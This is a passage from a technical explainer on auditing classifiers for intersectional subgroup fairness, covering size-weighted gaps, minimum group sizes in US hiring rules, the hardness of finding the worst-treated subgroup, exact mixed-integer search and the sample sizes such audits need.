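| All conjunctions | about 387 million | 18 |
| Linear threshold rules | more than 2¹⁵³ | 19 |
| Every set of attribute profiles | 2²⁶²¹⁴⁴ | 262,144 |

These figures assume that every combination of attributes can occur. The number of groups is a poor guide to the VC dimension. Full combinations have a VC dimension of only 1 because they don't overlap, so two people are either always in the same group or never in the same group. Threshold rules define vastly more groups than conjunctions, but their VC dimension is only one higher. Kearns and colleagues prove that the data needed to measure all size-weighted gaps at once grows with the VC dimension, so even an infinite collection of groups can be workable.

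### Group share times gap

Even a structured collection contains tiny groups. Kearns and colleagues deal with them by multiplying each gap by the group's share of the population. For statistical parity, they define

$$\alpha(g) = \Pr[g(x) = 1], \qquad \beta(g) = \big|\Pr[D = 1] - \Pr[D = 1 \mid g(x) = 1]\big|,$$

where D = 1 means that the classifier selects the person. So α(g) is the group's share and β(g) is its gap. The classifier satisfies the definition at level γ if

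$$\alpha(g)\,\beta(g) \le \gamma \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal{G}.$$

A group may therefore have a gap of up to γ divided by its share of the population. With γ = 0.01, a group that is half the population may have a gap of up to 0.02, a group that is a tenth may have a gap of up to 0.1, and a group that is one hundredth may have any gap at all.

In practice, groups lose the definition's protection before they get that small. The lender in the loan example selects 41% of applicants, so a group it rejects entirely has a gap of 0.41. The lender still satisfies the definition if that group makes up at most 0.01 / 0.41, or about 2.4%, of applicants. Among 1,000 applicants, it could reject all 24 members of a minority.

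The product of share and gap is how many more or fewer people in the group are selected than would be at the population rate, divided by the size of the whole population.

| Group | Share | Gap | Share × gap | Selected, compared with the population rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 45 more |
| B | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 3 fewer |
| C | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.042 | 42 fewer |

The size-weighted maximum is 0.045 and comes from group A, which is the largest and best-treated group. Group C has the lowest selection rate by far, but an auditor who set γ at 0.043 would flag A and pass C. This matters less when there are few groups, because A's surplus of 45 people equals the combined shortfall of B and C, so reducing it would help at least one of them.

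The weighting can also make very different treatment look the same. In the earlier example with unequal cells, Black women and white men both have a size-weighted gap of 0.05, although the classifier selected 150 white men and no Black women.

A group and its complement, meaning everyone outside it, always have the same size-weighted gap, because any surplus in one is an equal shortfall in the other. The definition is therefore lenient when either is small. The size-weighted gap equals α(1 − α) times the difference between the rates inside and outside the group, so it can never exceed 0.25. A γ of 0.05 is less strict than it may sound, since it is a fifth of that maximum.

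For false positive rates, α(g) is the share of the whole population that belongs to the group and has a negative true label. For false negative rates, it is the share that belongs to the group and has a positive true label. These weights are smaller than the groups' population shares, so the same γ is a looser limit. In the loan example, 50 of the 1,000 applicants are members of group C who would repay. The group's false negative rate is 0.18 above the overall rate, but the weighted gap is 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.009, which passes at γ = 0.01. Group A's gap in false positive rates is only 0.06, but 200 applicants are members of A who would not repay, so its weighted gap is 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.012, which fails.

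### The case for weighting, and the objection

Kearns and colleagues weight each group's gap by the group's size because rates in small groups are hard to estimate. Suppose a sample of 1,000 people includes ten members of some group. Changing the decision for one of those ten moves the group's selection rate by 0.1 but the size-weighted gap by less than 0.001. Because the weight shrinks the noise along with the gap, a moderate sample can be enough to estimate the weighted gaps for a very large collection of subgroups.

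The limit is loosest for small minorities, who may need the check most. The statistical argument doesn't fully justify this, because the noise depends on the number of group members in the sample, while the weight depends on the group's share of the population. In a sample of one million, a group with a 1% share has 10,000 members, and an auditor can measure its selection rate to within about one percentage point. Yet with γ = 0.01, the classifier could reject all 10,000 and still meet the limit.

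An auditor with more data could choose a smaller γ, but the same γ applies to every group. Limiting a 1% group to a gap of 0.1 requires γ = 0.001, which also limits a group of half the population to a gap of 0.002. Few people would want a rule that strict for large groups. Weighting each gap by a power of the group's share, such as the square root, is a compromise discussed later with sample sizes.

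One could also defend the weighting on moral grounds, since a gap in a large group affects more people. That is a reasonable way to decide which gap to fix first, but a weaker reason to call a classifier fair, because a member of group C has a 20% chance of a loan whether the group has 200 members or 20.

### Minimum group sizes

Another common approach is to ignore groups below a minimum size, which gives them a weight of 0 and all other groups a weight of 1. The table compares γ = 0.01 with a rule that limits the gap to 0.1 for every group that makes up at least 2% of the population.

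| Group's share | Largest gap allowed, γ = 0.01 | Largest gap allowed, 2% minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1% | Any | Any |

The cut-off protects groups between 2% and 10% better than size weighting does, but it gives a group at 1.9% no protection. It also lets someone game the metric by splitting a badly treated group of 3% into two halves of 1.5%, which removes it from the check. Splitting a group weakens the check under size weighting too, but less severely. If group C is split into two equal halves with the same selection rate, each half has a weighted gap of 0.021 instead of 0.042. Under either approach, an auditor who adds narrow groups to the collection should keep the broad ones too.

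If the aim is to avoid noisy rates, a percentage cutoff is also a worse choice than a minimum number of people. Two per cent of 200 people is four, far too few to estimate a rate, while 2% of 100,000 is 2,000, which is plenty.

### Minimum sizes in hiring rules

US hiring rules use percentage cut-offs, and they compare each group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group, not with the population's. The four-fifths rule is in the main federal text, the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) generally treats a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of "adverse impact". If the loan example were about hiring, group B would pass with a ratio of exactly 0.80, and group C would fail with 0.40.

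The guidelines call for records by sex and by race or ethnic group, but do not require combining the two. An employer whose applicants matched the example with unequal cells would have ratios of 1 for both race and sex even though it hired no Black women.

Under the EEOC's *Documentation of impact and validity evidence* (2016), larger employers should check for adverse impact at least once a year, but only for groups that make up at least 2% of the local labour force or of the applicable workforce. For groups that meet this threshold, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. If the numbers suggest adverse impact but are too small to be reliable, the EEOC guidelines allow evidence from a longer period, or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. Collecting more evidence is better for a small group than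 dropping it from the check.

Using the most-selected group as the reference can give a tiny group a lot of influence. If the loan example also had a group D of ten applicants and the lender selected nine of them, group A's ratio would fall from 1 to 0.56 and group B's from 0.80 to 0.44. Both groups would then fail, although the lender's decisions about their members would be the same. The population rate would rise only from 0.41 to 0.415. A minimum size for the reference group would prevent this.

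New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted a rule for automated hiring tools in 2023 under Local Law 144. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor divides each category's selection rate by the highest rate of any category. If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the category that scores above the median. The categories cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, so an audit of the example with unequal cells would show a ratio of zero for Black women.

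The city's auditors may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the audit data, but they must justify the omission and report the category's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate, so readers can still see how the tool treated it. The rule sets no pass mark. Enforcement began in July 2023.

The federal guidelines may not last much longer. The Justice Department's case against them rests on a 9 June opinion by its Office of Legal Counsel (2026) about Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. The Office of Personnel Management then removed references to the guidelines from its personnel regulations. On 16 October the White House received the EEOC's proposal to rescind the guidelines and a separate one from the Justice Department. Both were still pending later that month, according to the federal government's *Executive Order Review Search Results* (2026).

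The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda had projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that rescission would not end employers' liability for disparate impact. That liability comes from the statute, which only Congress can repeal.

### Large subgroups plus single attributes

A size cut-off applied to full combinations of attributes can miss a large group whose members are spread over many small subgroups. Suppose disabled people make up 10% of a population, and other attributes divide them into 16 equal subgroups of 0.625% each. A 1% minimum would exclude all 16 from the metric, even if a classifier rejected every disabled applicant.

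Kim and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2025, which they call subgroup-subset fairness. They start with all full combinations above a minimum size and add every single-attribute group, such as all disabled people. The auditor can also add all groups defined by two attributes, or any other union of combinations. If 𝒲 is the resulting collection, the gap for a model f is

$$\Delta(f) = \sup_{W \in \mathcal{W}} \psi\big(P_{f,W},\, P_{f,W^c}\big).$$

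Here P_{f,W} is the distribution of the model's scores inside the group W, P_{f,W^c} is the distribution outside it, and ψ measures the distance between two distributions. The supremum is the largest such distance over the collection of groups.

This definition differs from the max gap in two other ways. It compares each group with everyone outside it instead of with the whole population, so a large group no longer pulls the reference group towards itself. It also compares whole distributions of scores. Two groups can have the same selection rate even though one group's rejected members narrowly missed the cut-off and the other's scored near zero, which would matter if someone later moved the cut-off.

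Kim and colleagues prove a limit on how far the true gap is likely to exceed the one measured in a sample. The limit depends mainly on the size of the smallest group, or the smallest complement, and only weakly on the number of groups. With 50,000 records, going from 1,000 groups to 2,000 raises the part of the limit that depends on the number of groups by about 2%. Making the smallest group ten times smaller multiplies the same part by about 3.2. An auditor can therefore add many overlapping groups without raising the limit much, provided that none is small.

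One method of training a fair model uses a second model to predict group membership from the first model's scores. The first model is trained to make this prediction difficult while remaining accurate. The method needs only one such predictor for all the subgroups, because the predictor works with a weighted mixture of them, and training shifts the weights towards subgroups whose scores stand out.

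On two datasets with few sparse subgroups, the method performed about as well as both the algorithm of Kearns and colleagues and a simpler method that targets only single attributes. On Communities and Crime, where nearly every subgroup is tiny, it gave a better trade-off between accuracy and single-attribute fairness than either. Leaving the single-attribute groups out of the collection could make the model less fair on single attributes even when its measured subgroup fairness was good.

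The evidence for the smallest subgroups is much weaker. Kim and colleagues chose the minimum size that gave the best trade-off between accuracy and subgroup fairness on held-out data. For Communities and Crime, this was 0.1% of the records, or at most two communities, so the minimum excluded almost nothing. They also measured subgroup fairness by multiplying each full combination's share of the data by its gap and taking the largest result. For a subgroup with 1% of the data, that product is at most 0.01, however badly the model treats the subgroup, and 1,175 of the 1,180 subgroups are that size or smaller.

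Their breakdown by size supports this. Large subgroups stayed fair, medium ones stayed fair only if the minimum was not too high, and small ones had no guarantee of fairness even when the minimum was low. Members of a tiny subgroup get reliable protection only through the larger groups they belong to. This is enough for the disabled applicants, because the disadvantage extends across the whole group defined by that one attribute. It is not enough for a subgroup whose losses are offset by gains for other people who share some of its attributes.

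## How can the worst-treated subgroup be found among millions?

After choosing a collection of subgroups, an auditor still has to find the one with the largest gap. This can be hard even with unlimited data and exact selection rates. Ten groups are quick to check, but d yes-or-no attributes give 3ᵈ conjunctions, so each extra attribute triples the number to check.

| Yes-or-no attributes | Conjunctions | Time at a billion groups per second |
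|---|---|---|
| 18 | 387 million | 0.4 seconds |
| 30 | 206 trillion | 2.4 days |
| 40 | 12 quintillion | 385 years |

The amount of data needed to measure the size-weighted gaps grows only about in proportion to the number of attributes, d, so with many attributes the auditor runs out of computing time before data. Linear threshold rules make the search harder still, because with 18 attributes they can split 1,994 records into a group and its complement in up to about 7 × 10⁴³ ways.

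The auditor therefore needs a way to search without checking every group. Kearns and colleagues provided one by proving that auditing is equivalent to predicting labels when no rule predicts them perfectly, a well-studied problem in machine learning.

### Auditing as prediction

A method that accurately guesses a classifier's decisions from people's protected attributes alone can point to a badly treated subgroup. The attributes don't help if the classifier selects the same share of every subgroup, but if it selects a much smaller share of Black women than of other people, using race and gender will make the guesses right more often.

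The simplest theory of learning assumes that some rule in a given collection fits the labels perfectly. Agnostic learning drops that assumption, and weak agnostic learning also lowers the goal to doing slightly better than a coin toss. Given two margins ε ≥ ε′ > 0, a weak agnostic learner must find a rule with an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε′ whenever some rule in the collection has an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε. It must succeed with high probability and in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. With ε = 0.1 and ε′ = 0.05, for example, if the best conjunction is right 60% of the time, the learner must find one that is right at least 55% of the time.

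Under Kearns and colleagues' definition, if any subgroup has a size-weighted gap (its share times its gap) of at least γ, an auditing algorithm must return a subgroup whose size-weighted gap is at least γ′, which may be smaller than γ.

To connect the two problems, treat each subgroup as a guess: its members were accepted and everyone else was rejected. Let b be the overall selection rate, α the group's share of the population and r its selection rate. The guess is right for accepted members, who make up αr of the population, and for rejected non-members, who make up (1 − α) − (b − αr). Adding these and rearranging gives

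$$\Pr[\text{guess is right}] = \underbrace{\alpha b + (1-\alpha)(1-b)}_{\text{if membership made no difference}} + \; 2\,\alpha\,(r - b).$$

The last term is twice the size-weighted gap, with a plus sign if the classifier favours the group and a minus sign if it disfavours it. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) proves this identity in a slightly different form.

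When the classifier accepts exactly half the population, the first part equals 1/2 for every group, and the equivalence follows in both directions:

- If a subgroup has a size-weighted gap of γ, then either the guess "members accepted, others rejected" or its reverse is right with probability 1/2 + 2γ.
- If a guess based on a subgroup is right with probability 1/2 + η, the subgroup has a size-weighted gap of η/2.

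In the example where a classifier accepts only Black men and white women, Black men are a quarter of the population and have a gap of 0.5, so their size-weighted gap is 0.125. Guessing that only Black men were accepted is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing from race or sex alone. The learner has to be agnostic because no single conjunction predicts every decision.

The original proof by Kearns and colleagues uses a looser inequality in the first direction, so it guarantees only a subgroup with about half the largest size-weighted gap. With the exact identity, a learner that finds a nearly optimal rule also finds a subgroup whose size-weighted gap is close to the largest.

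Accuracy is a poor guide when the selection rate is not one half. In the loan example, where the lender selects 41% of applicants, guessing that everyone was rejected is right 59% of the time. Guessing that group A was accepted and the others were rejected is also right exactly 59% of the time, even though A has the largest size-weighted gap. The solution is to give different people different weights. Let D be 1 for an accepted person and 0 for a rejected one. Then, for n people,

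$$\alpha\,(r - b) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \in g} (D_i - b).$$

Each accepted applicant in the loan example counts for +0.59 and each rejected one for −0.41. Group C has 40 accepted and 160 rejected members, so its total is 40 × 0.59 − 160 × 0.41 = −42, which is its shortfall of 42 people. The auditor looks for the rule whose members have the highest total, then the rule whose members have the lowest. This is a cost-sensitive classification problem, meaning that mistakes on different people have different weights, and algorithms for agnostic learning can be adapted to solve it. To audit false positive rates, the auditor keeps only the people with a negative true label and uses the overall false positive rate as b.

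The auditor needs people's protected attributes and the classifier's decisions, plus true labels when checking error rates. A lender could undergo this kind of audit without revealing its model or the consumer data it buys.

### Hardness in the worst case

Because the two problems are equivalent, proofs that agnostic learning is hard also apply to auditing. Kearns and colleagues use them to show that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can audit every population when subgroups are defined by conjunctions or by linear threshold rules. The result holds for both selection rates and false positive rates.

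A worst-case theorem shows only that some populations are hard to audit, and those populations could be unusual. Hsu and colleagues therefore studied a simple population in which the attributes are independent and each follows a bell curve. Auditing linear threshold subgroups is hard there too, assuming that Learning With Errors, a problem from cryptography, is also hard.

Their proof constructs a classifier with a hidden pattern. Each person's score is a weighted sum of their attributes, with secret weights, plus a little noise. The number line is divided into thin stripes, and the classifier accepts people whose scores fall in every other stripe. Over a large group, the accepted and rejected stripes nearly cancel out. But a group whose scores start partway through a stripe near the centre has a small size-weighted gap, because part of that stripe is left uncancelled. Without the secret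 weights, telling these decisions from coin tosses amounts to solving Learning With Errors. No polynomial-time auditor can then reliably tell whether an unfair subgroup exists, let alone find one, although whoever chose the weights could name one immediately.

Hsu and colleagues also give an algorithm for an easier case, in which the threshold must pass through the centre of the bell curves. For any fixed tolerance, the algorithm finds in polynomial time a subgroup whose size-weighted gap is within that tolerance of the largest. An auditor can test whether the data have the properties the algorithm relies on, so finding no large gap can guarantee that none exists among subgroups of this kind. However, each of these subgroups contains exactly half the population, so the guarantee does not cover small minorities.

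*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) proves that even in this case, if Learning With Errors is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep within a tolerance that shrinks slightly faster than 1/√(log d) as the number of attributes d grows. This is compatible with the algorithm for a fixed tolerance. A fast method for Learning With Errors would invalidate the result, but it would not by itself make auditing easy.

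These theorems all concern how the amount of computation grows as attributes are added, so they don't rule out a quick audit of a real classifier on a dozen attributes.

### Ordinary learning methods as auditors

Logistic regression, boosting and neural networks often predict well on problems that are hard in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues point out that their equivalence holds for each dataset separately, so a method that predicts a classifier's decisions well on a dataset also finds an unfair subgroup in it.

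When such a method proposes a subgroup, the auditor can calculate that subgroup's gap directly, and the largest gap in the data must be at least that big. If the method finds no large gap, the auditor can't tell whether none exists or the method missed it.

The auditor that Kearns and colleagues used in their experiments can miss a badly treated subgroup. It fits a linear regression to the weighted decisions and puts everyone whose predicted value is above a cut-off into the subgroup. The regression's coefficients depend on the decisions only through their covariance with each attribute. In the race and sex example, the decisions have zero covariance with race and with sex, so both coefficients are zero and the regression predicts the same value for everyone. The auditor therefore finds no subgroup, even though "Black men", like every conjunction, is a linear threshold group.

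The same thing happens with any classifier that is perfectly balanced on every yes-or-no attribute, which is the extreme case of fairness gerrymandering. Adding products of attributes to the regression, such as "Black and male", would solve the problem for pairs of attributes, but the number of products grows quickly as larger combinations are included. In practice, models are rarely balanced this exactly, and regression did find subgroup gaps in models trained to be fair on single attributes.

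### Training against an auditor

An auditor can also help train a fairer classifier. Kearns and colleagues describe training as a game between a learner and an auditor, in which neither has to list all the subgroups. In each round, the learner picks the classifier with the lowest total of prediction error and penalties for the subgroups found so far. The auditor then looks for the subgroup that the learner's classifiers, taken together, treat most unequally.

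The final product is a mixture D of the learner's classifiers, one of which is picked at random for each decision. Ideally, it solves

$$\min_{D} \left[ \mathrm{err}(D) + C \cdot \max\!\Big(0,\ \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \alpha(g)\,\beta(g) - \gamma \Big) \right],$$

where err(D) is the error rate, α(g)β(g) is the size-weighted gap, γ is the largest gap allowed, and C sets the size of the penalty.

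If both players could always find their best move, one version of the game would come close to this solution in a polynomial number of rounds. The experiments used a simpler version called fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past moves, and which is guaranteed to converge only in the limit. The theoretical guarantee also allows the final gap to exceed γ by about 1/C. The experiments set C = 10, so the excess could be about 0.1, several times larger than any γ tried. The support for the method therefore comes from its experimental results.

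### The 2018 experiments

In 2018, Kearns and colleagues tested the method on the Communities and Crime data, where the task was to predict which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime. The learner used linear rules on all 122 features. The auditor searched for subgroups defined by linear thresholds on the 18 protected attributes, which included the racial make-up of each community and its police force, and incomes by race. The learner and the auditor both used linear regression, and the unfairness measure was the size-weighted gap in false positive rates.

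After about 8,000 rounds, most runs had roughly settled. The most accurate models had an error rate of 0.12, and the largest gap the auditor found in them was 0.025. Models with no detected gap had an error rate of 0.21. Predicting low crime everywhere gives an error rate of 0.30, so removing every detected gap halved the model's advantage over that rule.

Most of the improvement required a smaller increase in error than that. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up published that August, reduced the largest detected gap from 0.026 to below 0.005 while the error rate rose from 0.12 to 0.16. For a group whose low-crime communities make up a tenth of the data, that reduction shrinks the difference between its false positive rate and the overall rate from 26 percentage points to less than 5.

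The follow-up also compared the method with one that equalises false positive rates only on single attributes, using four datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Did training settle? | Did single-attribute training do about as well on subgroups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | Yes | No |
| Law School (passing the bar exam) | 2,053 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Adult (income of $50,000 or more) | 2,021 | 3 | Not after 180,000 rounds | No |
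| Student (course performance) | 396 | 5 | Poorly | No |

On three of the four datasets, single-attribute training left larger subgroup gaps than subgroup training did. This happened even on Adult, which has only three attributes. A few single-attribute models had a better combination of error and subgroup fairness than any model from the subgroup method. That would be impossible if both methods found the best solutions, so the regressions clearly missed some.

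Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that their models may look fairer than they are, because the auditor can miss subgroups. To check, they reduced the protected attributes in the Communities and Crime dataset to two, the percentages of white and Black residents, and calculated the gap for each of 400 threshold rules. Before fairness training, the largest size-weighted gap was 0.028, and 61% of the subgroups had gaps above 0.02. After about 1,300 rounds of training, no subgroup had a gap above 0.0028.

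The disparity changed direction over the rounds. The initial model wrongly predicted high crime more often in mostly white communities. By round 7 it did so more often in mostly Black ones, and by round 13 the disparity had reversed again. The swings then became smaller.

This is good evidence that the method works with two attributes, but searching over 18 is much harder. All the 2018 results also come from the data the models were trained on, so they don't show how large the gaps would be for new communities.

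### Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy

More recent work replaces regression with a search that can prove it has found the largest gap in the data. It began in 2025 with Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy, the measure by Němeček and colleagues that compares a subgroup's shares of two populations, μ and ν:

$$\mathrm{MSD}(\mu, \nu) = \max_{S} \big| \mu(S) - \nu(S) \big|,$$

where μ(S) and ν(S) are those shares and S ranges over all conjunctions of protected attributes. Besides accepted and rejected people, the two populations could be a training dataset and the census.

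For accepted and rejected people, the discrepancy is a rescaled version of the size-weighted gap, as *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* proved in 2026. Let p be the subgroup's share of accepted people and q its share of rejected people. Its share of the whole population is then α = bp + (1 − b)q. The accepted members of the subgroup make up bp of the population, so its selection rate is bp/α. Its size-weighted gap is therefore

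$$\alpha \left| b - \frac{bp}{\alpha} \right| = b\,|\alpha - p| = b\,\big| bp + (1-b)q - p \big| = b(1-b)\,|q - p|.$$

Dividing by b(1 − b) gives

$$|p - q| = \frac{\text{size-weighted gap}}{b(1-b)}.$$

The formula applies whenever the classifier accepts some people and rejects others. In the loan example, group C makes up 40/410 = 0.098 of accepted applicants and 160/590 = 0.271 of rejected ones, a difference of 0.174. Dividing group C's size-weighted gap of 0.042 by 0.41 × 0.59 also gives 0.174.

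For a given classifier, b(1 − b) is the same for every subgroup, so the same subgroup is worst under both measures. But a classifier can pass under one measure and fail under the other, because the conversion between them depends on the selection rate. A size-weighted gap of 0.01 corresponds to a discrepancy of 0.04 when the classifier selects half the population, but to 0.21 when it selects 5%. A fixed limit on the discrepancy is therefore much stricter for classifiers that select very few people or nearly everyone.

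The discrepancy stays small for small groups even after rescaling. If the lender rejected every member of a group that makes up 1% of applicants, the discrepancy would be only 0.01/0.59 = 0.017.

### Exact search

Němeček and colleagues find the worst conjunction by mixed-integer optimisation, a general method for problems in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. For every possible condition j, such as "female", a variable uⱼ is 1 if the conjunction includes that condition and 0 if not. For every person i, a variable yᵢ records whether the person belongs to the subgroup. If xᵢⱼ is 1 when person i meets condition j, two constraints tie these variables together:

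$$y_i \le 1 - u_j(1 - x_{ij}) \ \text{ for every } j, \qquad y_i \ge 1 - \sum_j u_j (1 - x_{ij}).$$

The left-hand constraint excludes anyone who fails a chosen condition, and the right-hand one includes anyone who meets them all. The solver then maximises the difference between the subgroup's shares of the two populations.

A solver can do this without listing every subgroup. It might split the search into conjunctions that include "female" and those that don't. For each part, it solves an easier problem in which the uⱼ can be fractions, which gives an upper limit on the discrepancy of any subgroup in that part. If the limit is lower than the largest discrepancy found so far, the solver can discard the whole part, which may contain millions of subgroups. In the worst case, it would still have to examine almost every subgroup, as expected from the hardness results.

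In practice, the search was usually fast. Němeček and colleagues tested it on ten datasets from the 2018 US census survey, with between 13,837 and 378,817 records. Five compared Californians with different outcomes, such as those earning more than $50,000 and those earning less. The other five each compared the populations of two states on 14 attributes, which gave 5.77 billion subgroups. For Hawaii and Maine, that is more than 400,000 subgroups per record.

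The experiments used five sample sizes with five random seeds each, for a total of 250 runs, and ignored subgroups with fewer than ten people. In all but 13 runs, the solver took at most ten minutes to find the subgroup with the largest discrepancy and prove that no other subgroup had a larger one. Those 13 runs all used large samples with many attributes. Two standard rule-learning programs, Ripper and a version of BRCG, found smaller discrepancies, and their results varied more from run to run.

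The 2026 paper compared exact search with GerryFair, the software that Kearns and colleagues released for their method. It used samples of 50,000 people from the five California datasets and treated the true outcomes as the decisions, so it measured disparities in the data, not in a trained model. For conjunctions, the solver found the provably worst subgroup in every dataset within ten minutes, though five minutes was not always enough.

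Linear threshold subgroups were harder. The solver could not prove within 10,000 seconds that it had found the worst one, but it consistently found subgroups with larger size-weighted gaps than GerryFair did. The comparison favours the solver somewhat, because some of its searches started from GerryFair's answer and could not do worse. But GerryFair still missed larger gaps, so it could pass a classifier that breaks the limit.

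On the full datasets, a typical search for linear subgroups came within 2% of its final value in a few minutes. The slowest case was the employment data, with 378,817 people, where the solver took about 1.3 hours to overtake GerryFair.

Conjunctions are also much easier to understand. In the data on travel time to work, the worst conjunction was white women. The linear rule for the same data had 18 coefficients, which make it hard to tell who belongs to the group. But conjunctions need age bands, which can hide a gap, as the lender's two bands did.

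If an exact solver finds no large gap, that is much stronger evidence that none exists than a failed regression, but Hsu and colleagues caution against treating it as proof. Commercial solvers are fast partly because they tolerate rounding errors and use complicated shortcuts to skip parts of the search, so they can occasionally miss a solution. A solver that stops early still provides an upper limit on the discrepancy in the remaining subgroups. If the largest discrepancy found so far is 0.03 and the limit is 0.05, then, rounding errors aside, no subgroup in the data has a discrepancy above 0.05.

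*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* also uses exact search for training, in a process much like the learner-auditor game. The solver finds a classifier, then searches for a subgroup whose size-weighted gap in false positive rates exceeds the limit. If it finds one, it adds a constraint for that subgroup and repeats the process. Training needed few constraints, even with millions of possible subgroups.

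| California dataset | Protected attributes | Conjunctions | Average number of constraints added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 1,229 | 3.8 |
| Travel time | 6 | 47,339 | 5.0 |
| Mobility | 11 | 11,567,699 | 0.8 |
| Employment | 11 | 18,381,599 | 22.5 |
| Public health coverage | 12 | 56,008,799 | 9.9 |

Each model trained on 10,000 people for up to four hours, with a limit of 0.01 on the size-weighted gap (0.005 for mobility, where an unconstrained model already met 0.01). The resulting linear classifiers were slightly less accurate than unconstrained ones. On the public coverage data, GerryFair's classifier was less accurate and exceeded the limit even on its training data. The solver's classifiers kept almost exactly to the limit on the training data. On another 10,000 people from each dataset, those constrained on conjunctions slightly exceeded the limit, mostly by less than half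 of it.

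## How many samples does it take to measure the largest gap?

An exact search finds the largest gap in a dataset, but an auditor usually wants the largest gap in the population behind the data. The sample complexity of a quantity is the number of data points needed to estimate or test it to a stated accuracy. For the max gap, sample complexity depends mainly on the size of the smallest group, and an audit with many attributes can require more people than exist.

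### One group

Suppose an auditor wants to know one group's selection rate r to within ε. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the rate r̂ among m randomly sampled members is off by ε or more:

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat r - r| \ge \varepsilon\,\big] \le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 m}.$$

If the auditor accepts a failure probability of δ, a sample of m = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) members is enough. With δ = 0.05, that is 185 people for ε = 0.1, 738 for ε = 0.05 and 18,445 for ε = 0.01. The number grows as 1/ε² because the typical error of an average shrinks as 1/√m, so halving the error takes four times as many people.

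Only members of a group help to estimate its rate. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026), which compares two protected groups, therefore measures sample complexity by the number of people required from each group. That number is of order 1/ε². If a group makes up 1% of the population, an auditor has to sample about 18,500 people at random to expect 185 members.

Some samples are too small to provide statistical evidence of a gap even if everyone in them is rejected. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme the decisions about a group of a given size must be to count as such evidence. The lender in the loan example rejects 59% of applicants. At that rate, five applicants have a 7% chance of all being rejected, so five rejections out of five would not be significant at the usual 5% level. If the lender rejected 95% of all applicants, even 58 rejections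 out of 58 would fall just short of significance.

### One unusual group among many

Suppose there are |𝒢| groups of equal size. Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider a seemingly easier task than estimating the max gap, in which the auditor knows that the gap is either zero or at least ε and only has to decide which. The error probability is the average of the chance of a false alarm when the gap is zero and the chance of a miss when it is at least ε, so a coin toss has an error probability of 50%. They prove that any test with an error probability of at most 1% needs at least on the order of |𝒢|/ε² samples.

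Their proof compares two possible worlds. In the first, every group has a rate of 1/2. In the second, one group has a rate of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \varepsilon\,\frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{|\mathcal{G}|-1},$$

and all the others still have a rate of 1/2. The fraction corrects for the unusual group pulling the average towards itself, so that its gap is exactly ε.

Data about the other groups look the same in both worlds, so only members of the unusual group can help the auditor tell the worlds apart. The auditor needs on the order of 1/ε² of them to detect a shift of ε, and only one sampled person in |𝒢| belongs to that group, so the total sample must be on the order of |𝒢|/ε².

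To make this precise, Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a single record, the distance between the two worlds is at most 4ε²/|𝒢|. Each further record makes the worlds a little easier to tell apart, and for n records the result is

$$2P_{\text{error}} \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{2\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon^2}{|\mathcal{G}|}\right)^{n}\right]}.$$

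### What 50,000 samples can do

Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this formula to find the maximum number of groups an auditor could handle with 50,000 samples. They set ε = 0.1 and require only an error below 45%, barely better than a coin toss.

At an error of 45%, the left side of the formula is 0.9. The square root must then be at least 0.1, which means that the expression in square brackets must be at least 0.005:

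$$\left(1 - \frac{0.02}{|\mathcal{G}|}\right)^{50{,}000} \le 0.995.$$

Taking logarithms gives 1,000/|𝒢| ≥ 0.00501, so there can be at most about 199,500 groups, or 2^17.6. Eighteen yes-or-no attributes give 262,144 groups, which is too many for any test.

An auditor with slightly fewer than 199,500 groups should not assume the sample is large enough. It would contain one person for every four groups, and about 78% of the groups would have nobody in the sample. The formula allows this many groups partly because its proof is about one particular unusual group, as if the auditor knew in advance which group to watch, whereas in a real audit any group could be the unusual one.

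A stricter limit comes from choosing the unusual group at random. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this kind of argument later in the same paper, for a metric that averages over the worst-treated groups. Applied to the max gap, it shows that a test can have an error of P_error only if

$$\left(1 + \frac{4\varepsilon^2}{|\mathcal{G}|}\right)^{n} \ge\; 1 + 4\,(1 - 2P_{\text{error}})^2\,|\mathcal{G}|,$$

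ignoring the small correction to the unusual group's rate. With 50,000 samples and ε = 0.1, this rules out an error below 45% once there are more than about 620 groups. Ten yes-or-no attributes, which give 1,024 groups, are already too many, even though the average group then has 49 people in the sample. By chance alone, some of the 1,024 sample rates will be far from 1/2, and one group with a true gap of 0.1 does not stand out among them.

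For an error of 5%, the limit is about 290 groups. With all 262,144 groups, an auditor would need at least 89 million samples to reach the same error.

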